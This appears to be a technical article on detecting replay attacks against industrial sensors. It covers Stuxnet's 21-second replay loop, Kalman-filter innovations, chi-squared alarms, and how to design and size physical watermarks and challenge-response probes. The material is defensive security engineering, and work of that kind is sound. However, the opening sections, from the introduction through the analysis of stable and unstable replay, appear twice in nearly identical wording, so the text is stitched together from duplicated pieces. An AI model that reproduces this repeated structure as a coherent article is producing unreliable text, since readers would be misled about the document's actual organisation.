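# Detecting Replayed Sensor Data with Physical Watermarks and Challenge-Response Probes

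## Replayed sensor data and why ordinary checks accept it

In a replay attack on a sensor, such as a pressure gauge, thermometer or power meter, someone records genuine readings and later reports them in place of the current ones. Burglars do the same thing when they loop old footage of an empty corridor on a guard's monitor. The replayed readings are hard to spot because they came from the real machine while it was working normally, and only their date is wrong.

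The usual defence is to disturb the machine in a way the attacker cannot predict and check that the disturbance shows up in the readings. A physical watermark is a small secret random signal added to the machine's input. A challenge-response probe is an unpredictable request or stimulus that a live device has to answer correctly and in time. The theory comes from control engineering, the design of automatic regulators for machines, and goes back to Mo and Sinopoli's 2009 paper. *Secure control against replay attacks* describes an attacker who does not know how the machine works, only that it is supposed to be running steadily. This is enough because an hour-old reading from a steady machine looks like a current one. The attacker does not have to decrypt the sensor's messages if he can resend them whole.

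The known industrial case is Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) reconstructed its older attack routine from the code. The routine ran on Siemens controllers, each of which handled the valves and pressure sensors of up to 984 centrifuges. Once triggered, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the gas pressure rise. The loop deceived the operators, the software alarm routines, and the plant's own control program, which kept running on the false inputs. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, the security firm Symantec's analysis of the same routine, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues describe 21 snapshots at one-second intervals and say it is unclear whether the attack succeeded. Many accounts, including Satchidanandan and Kumar's influential *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016),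 attach the loop to Stuxnet's later and more famous attack, which drove the centrifuge rotors to damaging speeds. According to Langner, this is the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet, and the speed attack instead suspended the legitimate control code, so any display of rotor speed would have kept showing the last normal value.

### The control loop and its alarm

The alarm routines at Natanz were fairly crude, but replayed data also gets past the much better alarm control engineers have. Explaining why takes a little mathematics.

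Time runs in steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The state x(k) is a list of numbers that describes the machine at step k (levels, temperatures, speeds). The controller sends a command u(k), and the sensors report a reading y(k):

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + v(k)

The matrix A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, B describes how commands act on the state, and C describes which parts of the state the sensors measure. The random disturbances w in the machine and v in the sensors are Gaussian with zero mean and covariances Q and R, respectively.

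The controller has no direct access to x, so it estimates it with a Kalman filter, the standard method for combining a model's prediction with a noisy measurement. Write x̂⁻(k) for the predicted state before reading k arrives and x̂(k) for the estimate after it. Each step then goes as follows:

z(k) = y(k) − C x̂⁻(k)

x̂(k) = x̂⁻(k) + K z(k)

u(k) = L x̂(k)

x̂⁻(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) = (A + BL) x̂(k)

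The innovation z(k) is the difference between the reading and the model's prediction of it. The gain K sets how far the estimate moves toward each new reading. The feedback matrix L turns the estimate into a command, and engineers usually choose it to minimise a weighted sum of squared state errors and squared control effort (the "LQG" cost). Once the filter has settled, the innovation has covariance S = CPCᵀ + R and the gain is K = PCᵀS⁻¹, where P is the covariance of the prediction error.

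On an honest machine the innovations are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and covariance S. This old result is the basis of the chi-squared detector, which adds up the squared, normalised innovations over the last T readings:

g(k) = Σ z(i)ᵀ S⁻¹ z(i), for i from k − T + 1 to k

With m sensors, g follows a chi-squared distribution with mT degrees of freedom and averages mT. The alarm sounds when g exceeds a threshold. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) shows how to set that threshold from the acceptable false-alarm rate, which is the chance that a system not under attack fails the check. The threshold depends only on that rate, the number of sensors and the window length, because dividing by S already accounts for the machine's noise. The average number of genuine readings between false alarms is one over the rate. At one reading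 per second, a test of single readings with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% will sound about every 17 minutes. The miss rate is the chance that replayed data passes.

For a water tank, let x be the level's deviation from its target in millimetres, and let the pump command add u millimetres per step, so that A = B = C = 1. With Q = 1 and R = 2, the filter equations give P = 2, S = 4 and K = 0.5, so the innovation has a standard deviation of 2 mm. The controller uses L = −0.5, which is optimal when squared level error is weighted half as heavily as squared pumping, both in square millimetres. With a window of ten readings, g averages 10 when the readings are genuine, and a threshold of 18.3 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%.

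This is a decent alarm. A leak, a stuck valve or a drifting sensor pushes the readings away from the predictions, and g climbs.

### Why a recording passes

Suppose the attacker now replays the recording. Let y′(k) be the recorded reading, x̂′⁻(k) the prediction the filter made when that reading was current, and z′(k) the innovation at that time. Yaghooti, Romagnoli and Sinopoli (2021), in *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems*, give a three-step derivation that treats the recording as the output of a "virtual system", a copy of the real one shifted in time.

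Start by folding the filter and the feedback into a single line:

x̂⁻(k+1) = (A + BL)(I − KC) x̂⁻(k) + (A + BL)K y(k)

This line held while the attacker was recording, with x̂′⁻ as the prediction and y′ as the reading. It holds again during the replay, with the same y′ but with whatever prediction the filter had reached when the tape started. Subtract one from the other and the readings cancel. Writing M for (A + BL)(I − KC), and ζ for the gap between the two predictions at the moment the replay begins, what remains is

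x̂⁻(k) − x̂′⁻(k) = Mᵏ ζ

Substitute this into the definition of the innovation:

z(k) = z′(k) − C Mᵏ ζ

Under replay, the innovation is therefore the recorded innovation plus a term left over from the splice. It does not depend on the machine's actual state x(k) or on anything the attacker does to the valves, so he could drain the tank without changing z.

If M is stable, meaning that all its eigenvalues are smaller than one in absolute value, its powers shrink to zero, and so does the leftover. The detector then computes g from z′, a run of ordinary innovations. Liu, Mo and Johansson state in *Active Detection against Replay Attack* that the detection rate converges to the false-alarm rate. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the miss rate goes to 95%. Moving the threshold does not help, since any change raises or lowers the alarm rates on genuine and replayed data together. An alarm during the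 replay is no evidence of an attack, because a tank that is not under attack would have set it off just as often.

In the tank, M = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The filter's prediction varies around the target with a variance of 1/3, so two predictions from unrelated moments typically differ by about 0.8 mm. The splice therefore shifts the first innovation by roughly 0.8 mm, the second by 0.2 mm and the third by 0.05 mm, while the normal scatter is 2 mm. On average, this raises g from 10 to about 10.2, still well below the threshold of 18.3, and the increase disappears after ten readings.

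The splice is visible if the attacker is careless. Suppose he recorded the tank when its level was 8 mm from today's. The first shifted innovation alone then adds 16 to g, the average of g rises to about 27, and the alarm probably sounds. But it sounds only around the splice, and an operator who resets it as a glitch will get no further warning. The attacker therefore wants a machine in steady state, as Stuxnet's programmers evidently knew. According to McDonald and colleagues, the code would not start recording until the valves had kept the same state for 300 snapshots, most pressures were within an expected range, and either one group of centrifuges had run for more than 35 days or all groups combined had run for more than 297. The wait could take about a month.

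A passive search for duplicate stretches of data would detect a loop as short as Stuxnet's, because real sensor noise never repeats exactly and a 21-second loop repeats it every 21 seconds. But this is a weak defence. An attacker can avoid repetition by recording for longer than the attack will last, as the standard attack model assumes, and can add a little noise to the recording to defeat a comparison with the plant's archive.

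### When the recording fails

If M is unstable, the leftover term grows with every step. Yaghooti and colleagues conclude that the detector will catch any replay that lasts long enough, and Liu and colleagues give a limiting detection rate of one. The time needed depends on the size of the initial mismatch and how fast it grows. If M's largest eigenvalue is 1.1, a mismatch that starts at 0.1 standard deviations of the innovation takes about 24 steps to reach one standard deviation.

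M can be unstable even in a plant that runs well, because it describes how the filter and the feedback behave when the machine's real responses no longer reach them. Some good controllers are unstable on their own, and only the machine's responses keep them stable. A replay cuts off those responses, and the controller diverges. This requires at least two state variables. In a machine with one, like the tank, A + BL is below one in size by design and 1 − KC always lies between zero and one, so M is stable.

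A designer could deliberately choose K and L to make M unstable, but only by moving away from the gains that minimise the running cost. The controller's commands would then diverge whenever a sensor froze, even without an attack. I doubt many plant managers would accept that.

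## Replayed sensor data and why ordinary checks accept it

In a replay attack on a sensor, someone records genuine readings and later reports them in place of the current ones, as burglars do when they loop old footage of an empty corridor on a guard's monitor. The attack is hard to spot because the replayed readings are real measurements from normal operation, and only their timing is wrong. Pressure gauges, thermometers and power meters are all vulnerable to it.

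The usual defence is to disturb the machine in a way the attacker cannot predict and check that the disturbance shows up in the readings. A physical watermark is a small, secret random signal added to the machine's input. A challenge-response probe is an unpredictable request or stimulus that a live device has to answer correctly and in time. The theory comes from control engineering, the design of automatic regulators for machines, and goes back to Mo and Sinopoli's *Secure control against replay attacks* (2009). The attacker in that paper does not know how the machine works, only that it should be running steadily. This is enough because an hour-old reading from a steady machine looks like a current one. The attacker does not have to decrypt the sensor's messages if he can resend them whole.

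The known industrial case is Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, reconstructed its older attack routine from the code. The routine ran on Siemens controllers, each of which handled the valves and pressure sensors of up to 984 centrifuges. Once triggered, it recorded the sensor values for 21 seconds, then replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the gas pressure rise. The loop was built to deceive the control-room operators, the software alarm routines, and the plant's own control program, which kept running on the false inputs. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, the security firm Symantec's analysis of the same routine, describe 21 snapshots at one-second intervals and say it is unclear whether the attack succeeded. According to Langner, Stuxnet's later and more famous attack,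 which drove the centrifuge rotors to damaging speeds, did not use the loop. It simply suspended the legitimate control code, so any display of rotor speed would have kept showing the last normal value. Many accounts, including Satchidanandan and Kumar's *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), attribute the loop to this later attack, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet.

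### The control loop and its alarm

Control engineers have a better alarm than a fixed limit on pressure, but replayed data doesn't trigger it either. Explaining why takes a little mathematics.

Time runs in steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The state x(k) is a list of numbers that describes the machine at step k (levels, temperatures, speeds). The controller sends a command u(k), and the sensors report a reading y(k):

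x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + v(k)

The matrix A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, B how commands act on it, and C which parts of it the sensors measure. The terms w and v are Gaussian noise in the machine and the sensors, with zero mean and covariances Q and R.

The controller has no direct access to x, so it estimates it with a Kalman filter, the standard method for combining a model's prediction with a noisy measurement. Write x̂⁻(k) for the predicted state before reading k arrives and x̂(k) for the estimate after it. Each step then goes as follows:

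z(k) = y(k) − C x̂⁻(k)

x̂(k) = x̂⁻(k) + K z(k)

u(k) = L x̂(k)

x̂⁻(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) = (A + BL) x̂(k)

The innovation z(k) is the difference between the reading and the model's prediction of it. The gain K sets how far the estimate moves toward each new reading. The feedback matrix L turns the estimate into a command, and engineers usually choose it to minimise a weighted sum of squared state errors and squared control effort (the "LQG" cost). Once the filter has settled, the innovation has covariance S = CPCᵀ + R and the gain is K = PCᵀS⁻¹, where P is the covariance of the prediction error.

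On an honest machine the innovations are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and covariance S. The chi-squared detector rests on this result. It adds up the squared, normalised innovations over the last T readings:

g(k) = Σ z(i)ᵀ S⁻¹ z(i), for i from k − T + 1 to k

With m sensors, g follows a chi-squared distribution with mT degrees of freedom and a mean of mT. The alarm sounds when g exceeds a threshold. Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, show how to set that threshold from an acceptable false-alarm rate, which is the chance that a system that is not being attacked fails the check. The threshold depends only on that rate, the number of sensors and the window length, because dividing by S has already accounted for the machine's particular noise. The average number of genuine readings between false alarms is one over the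 false-alarm rate, so a test of single readings, taken once per second, with a rate of 0.1% will still sound about every 17 minutes. The miss rate is the chance that replayed data passes.

For a water tank, let x be the level's deviation from its target in millimetres, and let the pump command add u millimetres per step, so that A = B = C = 1. With Q = 1 and R = 2, the filter equations give P = 2, S = 4 and K = 0.5, so the innovation has a standard deviation of 2 mm. Suppose the controller uses L = −0.5, which is optimal when squared level error is weighted half as heavily as squared pumping. With a window of ten readings, g averages 10 when the readings are genuine, and a threshold of 18.3 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%.

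This is a decent alarm because a leak, a stuck valve or a drifting sensor can push the readings away from the predictions, which raises g.

### Why a recording passes

The attacker now replays the recording. Let y′(k) be the recorded reading, x̂′⁻(k) the prediction the filter made when that reading was current, and z′(k) the innovation at that time. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (Yaghooti, Romagnoli and Sinopoli, 2021) gives the derivation by treating the recording as the output of a "virtual system", a time-shifted copy of the real one.

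Start by folding the filter and the feedback into a single line:

x̂⁻(k+1) = (A + BL)(I − KC) x̂⁻(k) + (A + BL)K y(k)

This line held while the attacker was recording, with x̂′⁻ as the prediction and y′ as the reading. It holds again during the replay, with the same y′ but with whatever prediction the filter had reached when the tape started. Subtract one from the other and the readings cancel. Writing M for (A + BL)(I − KC), and ζ for the gap between the two predictions at the moment the replay begins, what remains is

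x̂⁻(k) − x̂′⁻(k) = Mᵏ ζ

Substitute this into the definition of the innovation:

z(k) = z′(k) − C Mᵏ ζ

The innovation under replay is therefore the recorded innovation plus a term left over from the splice. It does not depend on the machine's actual state x(k) or on what the attacker does to the valves, so he could empty the tank without changing z.

Whether the detector can catch the replay now depends on M. If M is stable (all its eigenvalues are smaller than one in absolute value), its powers shrink to zero and so does the leftover. The detector then computes g from z′, a run of ordinary innovations. Liu, Mo and Johansson state in *Active Detection against Replay Attack* that the detection rate therefore converges to the false-alarm rate. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the miss rate approaches 95%. Moving the threshold does not help, because it raises or lowers the alarm rates on genuine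 and replayed data together. An alarm during the replay is also no evidence of an attack, because the tank would set off alarms just as often in normal operation.

In the tank, M = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The filter's prediction varies around the target with a variance of 1/3, so two predictions from unrelated moments typically differ by about 0.8 mm. The splice shifts the first innovation by roughly 0.8 mm, the second by 0.2 mm and the third by 0.05 mm, while normal scatter is 2 mm. This raises g from 10 to about 10.2 on average, below the threshold of 18.3, and the increase disappears after ten readings.

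The splice can trigger the alarm if the attacker is careless. Suppose he recorded the tank when its level was 8 mm away from today's. The first shifted innovation alone then adds 16 to g on average, which raises the average of g to about 27, and the alarm probably sounds. But it sounds only around the splice, and an operator who dismisses it as a glitch and resets it will notice nothing unusual afterwards. An attacker therefore wants to record a machine in steady state, as Stuxnet's programmers evidently knew. According to McDonald and colleagues, the code would not start recording until the auxiliary valves had kept the same state for 300 snapshots, most pressures were within an expected range, and either one group of centrifuges had run for more than 35 days or all the groups together for more than 297. The wait could take about a month.

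A passive search for duplicate stretches of data would find a loop as short as Stuxnet's, which lasted 21 seconds, because sensor noise practically never repeats over a long stretch. But this is a weak defence, because an attacker can record for longer than the attack will last, so the recording never has to loop, and can add a little noise to defeat a comparison with the plant's archive.

### When the recording fails

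If M is unstable, the leftover term grows. Yaghooti and colleagues conclude that the detector will catch any replay that lasts long enough, and Liu and colleagues give a limiting detection rate of one. The time needed depends on the size of the mismatch and how fast it grows. If the largest eigenvalue is 1.1, a mismatch that starts at a tenth of the innovation's standard deviation takes about 24 steps to reach one standard deviation.

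M can be unstable even in a plant that runs well, because it describes how the filter and the feedback behave when the machine's real responses no longer reach them. Some good controllers are unstable on their own and stay steady only because of those responses. A replay cuts the responses off, and the controller diverges. This can happen only in a machine with at least two state variables. With one, as in the tank, M is always stable because A + BL is below one in size by design and 1 − KC lies between zero and one.

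A designer could deliberately choose K and L to make M unstable, but usually only by moving away from the gains that minimise the running cost. The controller's commands would then diverge whenever a sensor froze for reasons other than an attack, so few plant managers would want it.

Replays can also pass under other kinds of feedback. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, note that this happens when the command is a direct function of the latest reading, u = h(y). The replayed readings then reproduce the old commands, and the gap between the filter's current predictions and those it made during the recording shrinks through the matrix A(I − KC), which is stable in any properly built Kalman filter. For a controller with its own internal memory, *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical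 Systems* (2022) arrives at a similar condition: the replay passes if the estimator's matrix and the controller's own matrix are both stable. This is now well enough established that *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that a loop of past output is a stealthy attack.

### Freshness

The algebra assumes a linear machine with Gaussian noise, but the reason behind the result is more general. The check compares each reading with a prediction computed from earlier readings and commands, and the commands are themselves computed from readings. During a replay, all of these readings come from the recording, so nothing in the comparison depends on what the machine is doing now. The remedy is freshness, meaning that the reading must contain something that did not exist when the attacker made the recording.

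Cryptographers faced the same problem with messages, which Weerakkody and colleagues illustrate with the Needham–Schroeder protocol. In this protocol, Alice uses a trusted server to send Bob an encrypted message containing a key for their conversation. If Eve obtains the key from an old conversation, she can resend the old message, which is still correctly encrypted, and Bob will believe he shares a key with Alice when he shares it with Eve. Bob can prevent this by first drawing a nonce, a random number used only once, and accepting only a message that contains it, since an old message cannot contain the new nonce. A physical watermark does the same job for a machine, because genuine readings contain the response to the random signal of the last few steps, while a recording contains the response to an earlier one.

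A digital signature or a message authentication code (a short tag computed from the message and a secret key) shows that a holder of the key produced the message and that nobody has altered it since. An attacker can still copy the message and its tag and resend both, so engineers put a timestamp or a nonce inside the message before they sign it. This stops replay by an attacker who can only tamper with the network.

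A signed timestamp does not protect against someone who can tamper at the source. The signing device attaches the current time to whatever number arrives at its input, so an old, recorded measurement gets a valid, current signature. Weerakkody and colleagues give the related example of an attacker who locally heats a temperature sensor, which corrupts the reading before any cryptography is applied. At Natanz the attack code sat inside the controller, between the electrical inputs and the control program, so any signature the program added would have been applied to the recorded data. Langner also thinks, with some uncertainty, that the code de-calibrated the pressure sensors, so that the separate pressure controllers treated rising pressure as normal. The hardest case is a party that owns the sensor, the network and the signing keys and has its own reasons to mislead, as when a data center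 reports its power draw to an outside verifier. Signatures still reduce the number of places where tampering can happen, but the verifier needs to know when the measurement was taken, and the timestamp only shows when the message was signed.

### What any probe needs

A probe can show that sensor data is fresh only if it contains a secret. *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Satchidanandan and Kumar, proposes a scheme in which the actuator (the device that carries out commands) adds a random signal to the command. The sensor, which may be malicious, does not know the signal's values. An attacker who can read or guess the signal in advance can add the expected response to the recorded data.

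The stimulus must also physically affect the sensor. A probe that disturbs the pump affects the level gauge but not a thermometer in the next room, so an attacker could keep replaying the thermometer's readings without that probe detecting it.

The verifier then needs a model of the response's size and noise, because otherwise it cannot tell a missing response from a small one. In the tank, one extra push of 4 mm shifts the next reading by an average of 4 mm, the one after by 2 mm and the third by 1 mm, as the controller corrects it. The verifier has to detect these shifts against an innovation scatter of 2 mm.

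The same numbers show that within a few steps the effect of the push becomes too small to distinguish from the noise, so the verifier has to check the response immediately. A deadline also matters because an attacker with enough time may be able to calculate the right response, or run the real machine just long enough to produce it, and send that.

Finally, the comparison has to happen somewhere the attacker does not control. During the Stuxnet attack, the legitimate control program kept running, but its commands no longer reached the valves and its inputs came from a 21-second recording played in a loop. If the program had added a random signal to its commands, the recording would not have contained the response, and a check inside the program would have detected the replay. But the attack code controlled the program's inputs and outputs, so it could have suppressed any alarm sent through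 them.

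## Choosing and sizing the secret signal

Mo and Sinopoli proposed a remedy in the same 2009 paper that described the attack, and it changes one line of the control loop. At every step the controller draws a random value and adds it to the command it was going to send anyway:

u(k) = L x̂(k) + e(k)

The watermark e(k) is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance D. It is independent from one step to the next and independent of the noise in the machine. (Many papers write Q for D and 𝒜 for the matrix M.) Because its mean is zero, the watermark does not push the machine off target on average. Only D is left to choose. It sets how hard the watermark shakes the machine and, if there are several actuators, which of them it uses.

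The controller generates e(k), so the Kalman filter can include it in the prediction:

x̂⁻(k+1) = (A + BL) x̂(k) + B e(k)

When the machine is not under attack, the actuator applies the same e(k) that the prediction uses, so the prediction and the sensor reading shift together. The innovation covariance S and the false-alarm rate therefore do not change.

### What the signal adds under replay

Take the subtraction that explained why a recording passes and repeat it with the watermark included. Let e′(k) be the watermark that was running when the attacker made the recording, and δ(k) the gap between the filter's current prediction and the one it made back then. The readings cancel as before, but the two watermarks do not:

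δ(k+1) = M δ(k) + B (e(k) − e′(k))

z(k) = z′(k) − C δ(k)

Without a watermark the gap died away as Mᵏζ. Now every step feeds it again. One watermark of covariance D, passed through this recursion for long enough, builds up a covariance U that satisfies

U = M U Mᵀ + B D Bᵀ

This is the same as adding up BDBᵀ, MBDBᵀMᵀ and so on, which converges when M is stable. The signals e and e′ are independent and have the same covariance, so the gap has covariance 2U, and the innovation under replay has covariance

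S + 2CUCᵀ

During a replay, the average of the chi-squared sum g rises from mT to mT + 2T tr(S⁻¹CUCᵀ), where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The increase lasts as long as the replay does.

The factor of two arises because the recording lacks the response to the current watermark and contains the response to the old one. If the attacker made the recording before the operator switched the watermark on, there is no old response and the increase is half as large. The defender knows e(k) exactly and can therefore predict the part of the gap due to the current watermark, so a test that uses this knowledge does better than the chi-squared sum.

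### What the signal costs

Write the LQG cost J as the long-run average of xᵀWx + uᵀVu, with weight matrices W and V. Liu and colleagues give the cost with the watermark as

J′ = J + tr[(V + BᵀHB) D]

The matrix H solves the usual equation for the optimal controller, H = AᵀHA + W − AᵀHB(BᵀHB + V)⁻¹BᵀHA. xᵀHx is the penalty incurred in bringing the machine back from a deviation x under optimal control. So V penalizes the random push itself, and BᵀHB penalizes the deviation it causes.

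The added cost and the increase in innovation covariance are both linear in D. The noise does not change the best feedback matrix L, so an engineer can keep an existing controller and choose D afterwards. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) points out that the designer would otherwise have to recompute the optimal gain for every candidate covariance before knowing its cost.

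This separation holds for the standard LQG problem but can fail for other performance measures. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* therefore optimises the control law, the signal's strength and the input channels that carry it together. The exact formulas also no longer apply to nonlinear machines, for which *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) uses sufficient conditions on detection and cost.

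### A machine with one state variable

Suppose a machine loses a tenth of any deviation at each step, so that A = 0.9, with B = C = 1. Let the noise variances Q and R and the cost weights W and V all equal 1. The filter equation is P = 0.81P/(P + 1) + 1, or P² − 0.81P − 1 = 0, which gives P ≈ 1.484. Then S = P + 1 ≈ 2.484 and K = P/S ≈ 0.597. With these values, the equation for H is the same as the one for P, so H ≈ 1.484 and L = −0.9 × 0.597 ≈ −0.538. Then A + BL ≈ 0.362 and M ≈ 0.362 × 0.403 ≈ 0.146. The baseline cost is about 1.91, of which 1.62 is the variance of the state and 0.30 the variance of the command (the parts are rounded).

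Adding a watermark of variance 0.1, or standard deviation 0.32, raises the control cost by about 0.25, or 13%, because each unit of watermark variance adds V + BᵀHB ≈ 2.484. A little more than half of the increase comes from the actuator, as the variance of the command rises from 0.30 to 0.43. The variance of the state rises from 1.62 to 1.73, which few operators would notice.

In return, U = 0.1/(1 − 0.146²) ≈ 0.102, and the innovation variance under replay rises by only about 8%, from 2.484 to 2.688. The ten-reading chi-squared alarm, with its threshold at 18.3, would sound on roughly 8% of replayed windows, compared with 5% of genuine ones, so the defender needs a longer record or a better test.

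A larger signal scales both columns together:

| Watermark variance | Standard deviation | Added cost | Rise in innovation variance under replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.025 (1.3%) | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.25 (13%) | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.24 (65%) | 41% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.48 (130%) | 82% |

For this machine, each extra 1% of innovation variance raises the running cost by about 1.6%. The operator bears this increase continuously but benefits only if someone attacks.

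A less noisy sensor makes replay easier to detect at the same control cost. If the noise variance R falls from 1 to 0.25, which halves the sensor's typical error, a watermark of variance 0.1 raises the innovation variance under replay by 14% instead of 8%. The watermark's control cost is still 0.25, because H does not depend on the sensor. Where a better sensor is cheap, it is probably worth buying before strengthening the watermark.

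### Which inputs to disturb

With several actuators D is a matrix, and the designer has to decide which inputs to shake, in what proportions, and whether they should move together. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, treat this as getting the most detection for the control performance given up. Since both quantities are linear in D, the problem takes a compact form. Write N = V + BᵀHB for the price matrix and collect the detection terms in

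F = Σ (MⁱB)ᵀ CᵀS⁻¹C (MⁱB), for i from 0 upwards

The designer then chooses the covariance matrix D that maximises tr(FD) subject to tr(ND) ≤ θ, where θ is the largest cost increase the operator will accept. The designer can also fix the detection level and minimise the cost. Liu and colleagues note that the two versions have the same solution up to a scale factor.

The best D can always have rank one. Any covariance matrix is a sum of terms of the form hhᵀ, where h is a list of proportions in which the actuators move. Each term adds hᵀFh to detection and hᵀNh to the control cost, regardless of the other terms. For a fixed control cost, a designer can therefore maximize detection by using only the direction h with the highest ratio of detection to cost, which is the top eigenvector of N⁻¹F. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) proves the equivalent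 result for a stable machine without feedback, and shows that the solution is unique unless another direction ties for the highest ratio.

Rank one means that the controller needs only one random number per step. It multiplies that number by the fixed list h and sends each actuator its share, so the signals sent to the actuators stay in fixed proportion to one another. A 2014 doctoral thesis, *Secure Detection in Cyberphysical Control Systems*, proves that one signal is enough regardless of how many inputs and outputs the system has. Since h can spread that signal over several actuators, the proof doesn't show that one actuator is enough. The largest shares tend to go to inputs that can be disturbed with little loss of control performance and that strongly affect a sensor with little noise.

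The defender wants a high probability of catching a replay at a fixed false-alarm rate, and the average of g is only a proxy for this. *Optimal Chi-squared Detector of Replay Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) optimises that probability directly and again arrives at a covariance of rank one.

The optimal watermark can leave some sensors unprotected, because the formulas assume that the attacker replays every sensor at once. Suppose a plant has two separate copies of the machine above, and the second has a sensor with noise variance 4. A watermark of variance 0.1 adds 0.25 to the control cost on either copy, but it raises the innovation variance by 8% on the quiet one and only 3.5% on the noisy one. The optimal D therefore puts the whole budget on the quiet copy, and an attacker who replays only the noisy sensor faces no watermark. Splitting the budget evenly would cover both copies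 and keep about 71% of the detection figure that the optimisation maximises. Anyone protecting a plant whose parts can be attacked separately should require a minimum watermark response at each sensor that matters and optimise only what is left of the budget, even though the resulting D will usually have a rank above one.

### Signals with memory

An independent signal forgets its past at every step. Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2015), in *Physical Authentication of Control Systems*, allow signals that are correlated over time. They generate the watermark from a small linear system driven by fresh noise (a "hidden Markov model"):

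ξ(k+1) = A_h ξ(k) + φ(k)

e(k) = C_h ξ(k)

The designer caps the size of A_h's largest eigenvalue at ρ, which is below one. Lowering ρ from near one toward zero shortens how long the signal's memory can be, until its values at different times are almost independent. The best signal within the cap is a noisy oscillation at a single frequency, whose correlation with its own past fades as ρ to the power of the time lag. The method finds this signal by working out the best mix of actuators for each frequency and then comparing the frequencies.

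Memory helps because machines respond more strongly at some frequencies than at others. When M is a single positive number, the machine responds most strongly to slow changes, so the best signal is a slow random drift. Its effect U is (1 + Mρ)/(1 − Mρ) times that of an independent signal with the same variance. In the example, ρ = 0.9 gives a factor of 1.3, so the innovation variance under replay rises by 10.7% instead of 8.2%.

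This improvement does not increase the control cost. When L is the optimal gain, the extra cost is the average of eᵀNe, which depends on the signal's variance and not on its timing. A slow drift moves the state further than independent noise does, but the controller uses less effort because the drift and the corrections partly cancel. In the example, the total is 0.248 in both cases.

Correlation makes the signal easier to predict. With ρ = 0.9, someone who learns today's value can predict 81% of the variance of tomorrow's, compared with none for an independent signal. A slowly drifting signal can also stay near zero for many readings in a row, so a short window may contain hardly any disturbance to detect. At ρ = 1, the watermark is a constant offset. The recording contains the same offset, so the difference e − e′ is zero and the watermark does not help detect the replay.

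For a machine that responds as fast as the one in the example, a factor of 1.3 hardly justifies the loss. In a slow machine with M = 0.8, the factor would be about 6, so some memory is probably worth having. *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017) keeps the added Gaussian noise independent and adds memory by also dropping control commands at random, with the drops correlated in time.

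Real actuators can require a watermark with some memory, meaning that its current value depends on earlier ones. Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra (2022), in *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS*, tested a watermark on WADI, a scaled-down city water network built for research. They moved the valves that feed the consumer tanks and measured the effect with flow meters. They had to hold each random valve position until the flow settled, because the flow was unpredictable otherwise. Longer holds also reduce energy use and wear, but they give an attacker more time to learn the current value. Ahmed and colleagues expect wear to matter little with modern equipment, citing pneumatic valves rated for over 200 million cycles, which is a little over six years at one move per second.

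The interval between readings should be chosen together with the watermark's covariance. Yaghooti and colleagues show that very fast sampling makes a chi-squared detector ineffective if its window holds a fixed number of readings. The noise variance of each reading is inversely proportional to the interval, so at short intervals the noise hides the watermark's response. Very slow sampling hurts too, because control gets worse. They fix an interval, solve for the best covariance within the cost budget, and repeat with other intervals to find the one with the best detection.

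### Design errors and how they show

A covariance that is optimal in theory can still fail in the plant. The simplest check is for the operator to stage a replay attack by recording an hour of readings with the watermark running, feeding them back to the detector the next day, and comparing the alarm rate with the rate on live data. This test catches only some design errors.

If the signal is too small, a trial replay sets off alarms about as often as live data does. The formulas predict this for a watermark of variance 0.01 in the example. They can also overestimate how well a small signal works, because they use a linear model, which assumes that halving the input always halves the response. At WADI, small changes in valve position did not show up at the flow meter.

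**The input barely reaches the sensor.** The trial replay passes here as well, so the operator needs another test to tell the two errors apart, such as making one large change to the input while watching the sensor. If the reading hardly moves, strengthening the watermark is an inefficient fix. Its effect on the innovation variance is proportional to the square of the coupling between input and sensor, so an input that moves the sensor a tenth as far needs a hundred times the watermark variance for the same detection.

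The coupling can also change with the operating point. At WADI, the flow varied little when a valve was less than 20% open and was close to its maximum above 45%. Ahmed and colleagues therefore overrode the normal flow controller and drew valve positions uniformly between 25% and 45%. This is a much bigger intervention than adding a small signal to the optimal command, and the cost formula above does not cover it. They instead kept consumers' demand satisfied on average, within runs of at most 120 minutes. They acknowledge that watermarking does not suit every type of control, especially valves or pumps that only switch on and off.

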